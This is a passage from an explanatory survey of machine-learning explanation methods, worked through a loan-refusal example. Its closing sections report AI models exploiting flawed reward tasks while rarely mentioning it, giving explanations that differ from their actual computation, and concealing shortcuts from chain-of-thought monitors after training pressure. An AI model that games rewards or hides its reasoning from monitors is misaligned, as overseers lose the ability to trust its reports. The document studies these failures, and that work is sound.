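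*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought LIME, several methods for neural networks and earlier uses of Shapley values into one framework, called SHAP. All these methods explain an output as a sum of scores, one per feature. Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing feature must get zero (missingness), and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, corrects their proof and establishes uniqueness from a slightly different list of conditions that includes a form of symmetry between features.

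Popular importance measures lacked consistency, which seems like a minimal requirement. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes two small decision trees that predict illness from fever and cough. The trees are identical except that the second adds extra risk for a cough. Two standard importance measures for trees nevertheless score cough lower than fever in the second tree.

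The uniqueness result applies only after somebody has defined v(S) by deciding what the model should receive in place of a "missing" feature. The loan calculation used one clean file as the reference. If the bank instead compared our applicant with someone who had a low income but no other problem (score 0.55), income would get 0, debt −0.15 and the late payment −0.20. SHAP normally averages over many past records instead of using a single reference person, but somebody must still choose which records supply the missing values. Using all records creates unrealistic people, such as a retired 19-year-old. If the values come only from records that resemble the applicant in the known features, a feature that the model never uses can receive a large score because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but usually compute it in the first,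 by assuming that the features are independent.

Even a score of zero is ambiguous. *Null importance* (2026) points out that its meaning depends entirely on how v is defined. Under some definitions, a feature can also score zero because it raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel.

### One refusal, several sets of scores

A more direct way to measure how each fact affected our applicant's score is to remove that fact and leave everything else unchanged. Removing the low income raises the score from 0.20 to 0.35, as does removing the high debt. Removing the late payment raises it to 0.40. These increases of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20 add up to 0.50, which is more than the whole gap, because the extra 0.10 penalty for having both low income and high debt disappears when either is removed, so it is counted twice.

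| Method | Low income | High debt | Late payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a clean file | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Shapley values, compared with a clean file but low income | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| LIME, weight cut to a quarter per changed fact | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| Removing one fact at a time | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same formula, but Shapley values divide up a gap, while removal measures the effect of one change. A reader who confuses the two and sees −0.10 next to "low income" will probably assume that a better income would have raised the score by 0.10, when it would have raised it by 0.15. The rows also don't show how to reach the cut-off of 0.50, which requires a counterfactual explanation.

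*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies dozens of methods by choices such as the baseline, the meaning of "missing" and how the input is altered. It argues that much of the confusion about attribution comes from leaving these choices unstated. If a bank published scores without describing its reference applicant, for example, customers could not interpret them.

### Gradients and heat maps

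A developer with access to the inside of a neural network can get scores without making altered copies of the input. Training a network already requires computing gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as some number in the network changes. The same procedure can compute gradients for the input. For an image x and a class score S, the gradient ∂S/∂x has one value for each pixel, showing how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would affect the score. A picture of these values is called a saliency map.

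A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If a network is already certain that it sees a bird, small changes to the bird's pixels may hardly alter the score, so the gradient is close to zero exactly where the evidence is. Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by starting from a blank baseline image x̄ and adding up the gradients along the way to the real one:

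IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The loan example shows the difference if we treat its features as continuous. The gradient for income at our applicant is −0.05 − 0.10·D = −0.15, the same number that removal gave. Integrated gradients from the clean file give income −0.10, because debt rises along with income and the extra penalty comes in gradually. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both sum to the gap, and they give the same scores in this example, though they can differ in general.

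Class activation maps use a late layer of an image network instead of the pixels. Such a layer consists of many small grids, each of which records roughly where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, weights the grids by these averages, adds them up and keeps only the positive part. The result is a blurry heat map over the region that supported the class. Two refinements are meant to give cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

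### What the scores cost to compute

Gradients are cheap. A plain saliency map takes one backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients take perhaps twenty.

Exact Shapley values can be extremely expensive, because the formula needs the model's output for every subset of features. Three features have 2³ = 8 subsets, but 30 features have more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as features are added. In practice people sample the subsets. Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with one particular weighting. A copy that keeps s of the n features gets the weight

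(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. With these weights the linear fit produces Shapley values, so a single regression estimates all of them together.

Sampling still requires running the model many times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining how a large network classified one image took about ten minutes.

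Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a faster way to compute exact scores for models made of decision trees. Only a few features matter on any path down a tree, so their algorithm, Tree SHAP, sends all subsets of the features down the tree at once and tracks what share of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. For n features and T trees of at most L leaves and depth D, computing time grows in proportion to T·L·D² instead of T·L·2ⁿ. With 100 features and depth 10, that replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with a factor of 100. They explained one output of a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. Black-box models of this type, including XGBoost, are standard for tabular data, so a lender that uses one cannot plausibly say that computing time prevents it from scoring the reasons for each refusal.

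### Heat maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps that seem to explain a network's labels well, such as one that covers the bird in a photograph labelled "bird", depend on the network at all. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end and working back to the input. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so an explanation of what it had learned should have changed completely.

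The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same picture at every stage. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could fit them only by memorising, and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on those labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. The maps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

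Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible after several stages of randomising, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all similarity to the original almost at once. The bird stayed visible because the formula multiplies by (x − x̄), which keeps the image in the map whatever the gradients are. A person looking at the map could therefore mistake a network with random parameters for a working one, while a statistical comparison that includes the signs would detect the difference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

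Designers responded by building methods that pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies a method that multiplies gradients by the input, so that the outline of a handwritten 3 vanishes when it should. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to a new image model's maps, which also change as they should. The test has become a useful minimum, but passing it doesn't show that a method is accurate, because the method's output could change with every parameter and still misrepresent what the parameters do.

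### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They accepted different numbers because they knew the methods used different scales, but they were bothered when the methods chose different top features or gave a feature opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

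The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. For a network trained on COMPAS records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

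Some of this disagreement is the mismatch from the loan example on a larger scale. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. They should be expected to, because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, and the second measures an input's contribution relative to a baseline. A user who knows which measure matters for the task can choose between them.

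Few of the users Krishna and colleagues studied chose that way. The researchers showed conflicting explanations to people from universities and companies and asked how they would resolve the conflicts. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts in which it appeared.

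*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This makes the explanations more consistent and may favour models that really are simpler. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Retraining a model can also change the scores, even when the scoring method stays the same. Li's simulated credit scores showed this for several black boxes, and two papers from 2026 explain why more data may not help. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of models on 24 data sets. It proves that if the true relationship contains an interaction between features, equally accurate models of different types can keep producing different attributions however much data they have. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two strongly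 correlated features have equal effects, their order flips in about half of all retrainings, and switching to another version of SHAP does not help. When one feature matters sufficiently more than the other, their order is stable under every version.

This is awkward for a bank that has to give the main reason for refusing an applicant. If low income and high debt usually go together and matter about equally, chance in the training run may decide which one the refusal letter lists first. The bank could avoid that by retraining the model a few times and reporting the two reasons as tied.

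### Biased models that look fair

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest model owner can build a classifier that discriminates by race in real cases, while LIME and SHAP produce innocuous explanations of it. Both methods are vulnerable because they test the model on artificial cases, where its outputs need not resemble those for real ones.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS version of this experiment and then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which were much better at revealing the bias. Those combinations help against the deceptions tested, but a firm that knew which one an auditor used could try to design around it. Attributions supplied by a firm therefore can't show that it doesn't discriminate.

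### What a score cannot tell you about the model

An applicant with a score of −0.20 for income would want to know whether earning a little more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models the score may give no information about this, even if the bank is honest, the method passes the sanity checks and everyone agrees on the baseline.

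The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

An input's score may not show how changing that input would change the output, even in a model with only one feature. If that feature is income, completeness requires its score to equal the applicant's output minus the average output. Suppose two models both output 0.40 for an applicant earning 20,000, and both average 0.60 over all applicants. Income then scores −0.20 in both. But as income goes just above 20,000, the first model's output can rise while the second's falls before recovering, so a small pay rise would help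 the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any case, any feature and any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, as long as the model can take enough shapes. They treat the user's inference as a statistical test. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. For any rule that relies only on the scores, the worst case satisfies

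specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The same goes for checking whether a model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem does not allow.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so experiments tested the methods on five tabular data sets and three sets of images. Each experiment used ten networks trained on the same data set and compared the scores with the effects of small changes to the features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because networks trained on tables can be quite simple. On images, every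 method was about as good as guessing.

Their remedy is to decide what one wants to know and then test the model directly. To find out whether a pay rise would help, one can rerun the application with the higher income. This can take many runs when the question involves a range of values or several features. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to check, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a smooth model reacts to small changes in ten pixels. A computer can easily do that many, so the theorem undermines one popular kind of explanation but does not affect others.

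Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this result and identify its limits in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Our applicant's score already rules out some of the models the bank might be using. The researchers call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of the remaining models to narrow down how the bank would treat other people. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree has limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general and become informative when the function cannot bend or climb too sharply.

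Günther and colleagues suspect that, in general, local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. This supports Rudin's preference for models people can read, but it doesn't rule out models that are more complex than a scorecard and more constrained than an arbitrary black box. A bank could publish its scores with a guarantee about the model, such as that an extra 1,000 of income never changes the result by more than 0.02. The scores would then carry information that they lack alone.

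### The model and the world

Haufe and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to a model that anyone can read. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to determine whether a patient's reading is high for someone that old. Age then receives a score even though it has no connection with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

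In the simplest case, a model has to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The perfect model is X₁ + X₂, which gives both features the same weight. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, common versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to features like X₂. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for this importance in a similar two-feature case.

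One reply is that the scores are right, since the model does multiply X₂ by 1 and attribution is only meant to describe the model. That answers the charge of unfaithfulness, but it doesn't help a doctor who sees a high score for age and rejects a good model because age is irrelevant to the disease, or a researcher who goes looking for a biological effect of age. A high score for sex in a loan model would be similarly hard to interpret, because the model might be using sex to discriminate or to correct another feature that sex distorts. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should state formally what a method is supposed to reveal, then test the method on artificial data with known answers.

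Karimi argues that the field has a ground truth, a correct explanation against which to check the others, though many researchers blame the field's disputes on the lack of one. This ground truth is the true causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable arises from its causes. Karimi offers two theorems: that under standard assumptions, anyone who had the true causal model could answer every question about the data, the model and the decision, and that anyone with a different causal model would get at least one answer wrong.

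The theorems are weaker than they sound. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, and the second theorem assumes that the questions are rich enough to tell any two causal models apart. Karimi denies that this is circular and compares the true model to the best possible classifier, which nobody ever has but which defines what researchers are approximating. Causal models are also hard to obtain, because unmeasured causes can make any discovery method give wrong results, and several models often fit even unlimited observations equally well. Karimi accepts that ordinary attributions may be good enough for spotting patterns or signs of bias.

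The causal argument is most convincing for questions about the world. Probing the bank's formula can't show whether a higher income would make our applicant more likely to repay, because that depends on why people default. Whether a higher income would change the bank's decision is also a causal question, but we can answer it by rerunning the application with a higher income.

Researchers can run the same kind of check inside a network by changing an internal quantity and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for patterns in a language model's internal activity with the measured effects of those patterns. Most of the apparent links between the two disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. When the researchers added emotional wording to a text, the scores identified the relevant patterns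 fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted such wording, the AUROC figures were 0.52 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the deletion shifted many patterns too little to detect.

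## What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation can show our refused applicant what would have raised the score from 0.20 to the cut-off of 0.50. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision to help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. For example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. Such an explanation doesn't require describing how the model works internally. The EU's highest court has since hinted that counterfactuals may satisfy data protection law.

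### The nearest approval

The method starts from the real input x and looks for the closest input x′ that would get the wanted output y′. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the target y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the real case. λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that the program adjusts the case and keeps the model's parameters fixed.

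The loan model allows only eight kinds of applicant, so we can try every change:

| Problems removed | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.35 | Refuse |
| High debt | 0.35 | Refuse |
| Late payment | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Low income and high debt | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Late payment and low income | 0.55 | Approve |
| Late payment and high debt | 0.55 | Approve |
| All three | 0.60 | Approve |

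The late payment had the largest attribution, but clearing it alone would not reverse the refusal. The applicant would also need either a higher income or less debt, and either pair of changes would be enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals in such cases, because the smallest change isn't always the most useful to know about.

Counterfactuals avoid one weakness of attributions, which can differ between models that make all the same decisions. The bank's formula, scorecard and rule list make the same decision for every applicant, so their counterfactuals are identical, even though the reasons they produced for this refusal were different. Models that make different decisions for some applicants can have different counterfactuals. Anyone with access to a model can also check a counterfactual with a single run of the model.

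### Which change counts as small

The two answers tie only if every change counts equally. When features are measured in different units, the choice of d can matter a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared differences as the distance, a change of one grade point counts as much as a change of one exam mark, although grades cover a much narrower range. For one strong student, the search barely changed the exam score and proposed a grade average of −1.6.

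A better distance divides each change by how much the feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Summing absolute rather than squared differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short. For the same student, the explanation became an exam score of 32.4 instead of 48, with the grades unchanged.

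For the two Black students among the five examples, the search raised their exam scores and also changed their race to white. An auditor would want to know about that change because it shows that the predictions depended on race, but it is useless as advice because the students can't act on it.

### Advice a person can follow

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. Our applicant can contest the late payment if the record is wrong. If the record is right, they can't undo it, and every approval in the table requires its removal. Fixing both income and debt only gets them to 0.40. The applicant therefore has an accurate counterfactual explanation but no recourse, at least until the late payment drops off the record.

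The bank could have discovered this before it used the model. Developers can build recourse into a model instead of looking for it afterwards, as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out. For instance, if the penalty for a late payment were 0.10 instead of 0.20, the applicant could reach 0.50 by improving their income and debt. Whether the bank should accept such applicants depends on how often they default.

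Methods for finding recourse usually require the change to be feasible, so it can't make anyone younger, and the resulting person to be plausible, so it can't produce a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this isn't enough, because changing one feature often changes others. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would be $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000, because it also adds $3,000 to savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is 225,000.

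Advice can also ask for too little. A farm that moves its rice paddy uphill to improve the yield may gain nothing, because higher ground is colder. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

min over actions A: cost(A), subject to f(x after A) = approval

Here "x after A" includes all the knock-on effects, so the search needs a causal model of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without one, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also had a different use in mind, checking a file for mistakes. Treating the features as independent is reasonable there, because a clerical error in someone's income doesn't change their savings, but it is much less reasonable for telling people what to do.

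### When the model changes first

Acting on advice can take months or years, and by then the bank may have a new model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that even retraining on the same data can invalidate the advice. One would expect this if many different models fit the data about equally well.

König and colleagues show that the advice itself can cause the model to change. Suppose an employer's model has learned that good programmers are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active there. Applicants can use software to generate that activity. Once enough of them do, activity no longer indicates skill, and the next model doesn't use it.

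In a simulation of college admissions based on real student data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80 per cent after the model was retrained. König and colleagues had set the effort required so that changing a sign of ability was more attractive than changing a cause of it, so the drop is an example of how badly such advice can fail rather than a typical result. When the advice concerned only causes of ability, acceptance rates held up in every setting they simulated. This advice is safer, but they prove that it can still fail in some circumstances.

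Competition creates a similar problem even if the model stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people apply for two places and the cut-off is 0.51. The two who miss out follow advice to raise their scores to about 0.51, then reapply alongside two newcomers. One newcomer has a higher score, so one of the reapplicants misses out again. Ceccon and colleagues trained a program on simulated applicants to recommend target scores that should remain sufficient for a fixed period. A higher target is more likely to remain sufficient, but fewer people will reach it.

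### What the search costs

Eight possibilities are easy to check, but with 30 yes-or-no features there are 174,436 ways to change between one and five of them, and each check requires running the model. Programs therefore use methods that avoid trying every combination. Karimi and colleagues list some that follow gradients, some that imitate evolution, and some that use logic solvers, which can guarantee how close their answer is to the smallest change that would alter the outcome.

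For a neural network, each step of following the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The program repeats the search for each value of λ and from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Ten starting points, ten values of λ and 100 steps would require 10,000 pairs of passes for one explanation. That takes very little computation for the law-school network, which had 941 parameters, but a lot for a model with billions. Finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) treated speed and cost as constraints on what is feasible.

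Large models also tend to have inputs that are hard to search. There is no readable text partway between two words, so a program has to try many rewordings. With photographs, tiny changes to many pixels can make the network change its label, so the nearest input with a different label often looks identical to the original. Finding a change that means something to a person usually requires a second model to generate realistic pictures, which adds computation.

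### Similar cases from the training data

Another kind of explanation uses past cases. The simplest version finds the training examples most similar to the new one. The bank could tell our applicant that ten earlier borrowers also had low income, high debt and a late payment, and that eight of them defaulted. Finding them takes one comparison per stored case and no retraining. The DARPA programme's radiology tool worked in a similar way.

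Someone again has to choose how to measure distance, and for images or text, two sensible measures may pick out quite different examples. Similarity also doesn't show that an example affected the model. The bank's model might have almost the same parameters if one of those ten borrowers had never applied.

### Removing one training example

Influence functions address this directly. They estimate how a model's output would shift if one example had been missing from its training data. The obvious way to find out is to remove the example and retrain, but that takes a full training run for every example. The influence function replaces it with a formula:

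change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

n is the number of training examples, and z is the one removed. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the training error on z changes with each parameter, and ∇f(x) measures how the output changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training error. Its inverse accounts for how much the remaining examples limit the parameters' movement.

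We can test the formula on a simple model that scores our applicant by the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. Two out of ten did, so the score is again 0.20. Removing one of those two would lower it to one in nine, or 0.111, a change of −0.089. The model's only parameter is the score, and with half the squared error as L, the Hessian is 1 and ∇L(z) is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. The formula therefore gives −0.80/10 = −0.08, close to the actual change of −0.089.

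Large networks are much harder. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which neural networks rarely reach, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the Hessian by working backwards through every step of training to compute the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. To test this, they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual changes in error with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. However, the language model test covered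 only the data used to fine-tune an already trained model.

Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as the training being traced. This took 15 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) for the image classifier, but the computation would be prohibitive for the full training of a large language model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of outputs, and they estimate the individual influences from a few well-chosen mixtures. They have tested this on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model, which is tiny by current standards.

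### How reliable influence scores are

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million parameters, the calculation overflowed, and almost 45 per cent of the scores were not usable numbers. Capping the values fixed the overflow, but the scores' correlation with actual retraining was then only about 0.2, near chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. MAGIC can therefore reliably show an example's effect over a short stretch of training, but so far not over a full run.

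Even the reliable scores describe only one training run. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. A developer who names one document as the source of a behaviour may therefore be describing an effect specific to that run. Patterns across whole categories of data did carry over between runs. Removing a category can also have a large effect. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after the researchers removed the same amount of data at random.

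Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring examples are relevant to the output. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test cases that only the model trained on all the sentences got right. Then they measured what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. The share was up to 86 per cent for phrases like "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", it was 30 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary keyword search.

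For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. In models trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. Some of these sentences may have helped the model, since it can learn about Paris from sentences that don't mention France, but they would not convince anyone looking for the source of the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues cite similar results for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

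Checking the scores by retraining takes a lot of computation even at small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for it. Few outsiders could afford to do this for a large commercial model, and even fewer have the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim about the data. In a dispute over whether a particular author's work influenced a model, each side could present scores from a different method, and a court could not easily tell which were right.

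## Explaining large language models

Influence scores trace an answer back to training data, but people who use a language model usually want to know how it got from their question to the answer. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large language model that reads our applicant's file and writes a one-page assessment ending in a refusal. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and attribution can score how much each earlier token contributed to each token the model writes. With 1,000 tokens in the file and 500 in the assessment, that gives 500,000 scores for the file alone, more than anyone could read.

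The bank could look only at the scores for the word "refuse". But if the model had just written "the risk is too high, so the bank should", those words would probably get high scores, and the bank would still need to find out why the model wrote them. As with tables, a high score on a word such as "divorced" also doesn't show how the model used it.

The bank can still rerun the case without the late payment, generating the assessment twenty times and counting the refusals. This shows whether the late payment mattered, but not how the model weighed it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when such a system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words over others. To find out, researchers study a model's written account of its reasoning and the numbers inside the network.

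### Asking the model why

Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no record of rules it can print to explain a decision. If a loan officer asks the model why it rejected an applicant, it generates the answer the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer matches the computation that led to the rejection.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a clear mismatch between how a model added 36 and 59 and how it explained the addition. Inside the network, one path approximated the answer while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which justifies the answer but is not how the model reached it.

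A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be faithful because the model computes the answer partly from that text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two further reasons to expect it to be informative. First, training rewards correct answers, so it favours reasoning text that helps produce them. Second, developers normally don't penalise a model for what it writes there, so training is less likely to suppress unwelcome content. But the model also does a great deal of computation that it never writes down, which may include the decisive step.

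### Planting a hint

To test for such omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. They then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Some answers change by chance, and the researchers estimate how many by counting switches to options the hint did not favour.

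Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both rates were lower on harder questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let wrong answers earn full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

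Those models are now old, and copying a hinted answer is easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything down. But a model may be unable to solve a problem with many steps without writing them out. So even if a model rarely mentions the hints it uses, its reasoning text may still be informative on long problems.

OpenAI's researchers tested this more broadly, with 13 evaluations in which another language model, called a monitor, acts as the reader. In some, the researchers plant a hint. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor's score is its sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, so a monitor that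 catches 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. Monitors did very badly on one test of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. When the researchers asked models afterwards whether they had used the hint, the reasoning a model wrote before replying helped monitors more than the reply itself, which is further evidence against just asking a model why it gave an answer.

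This kind of explanation can require more computing. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing. OpenAI calls this the "monitorability tax".

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high mark without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

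Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts also increased by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning text alone would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

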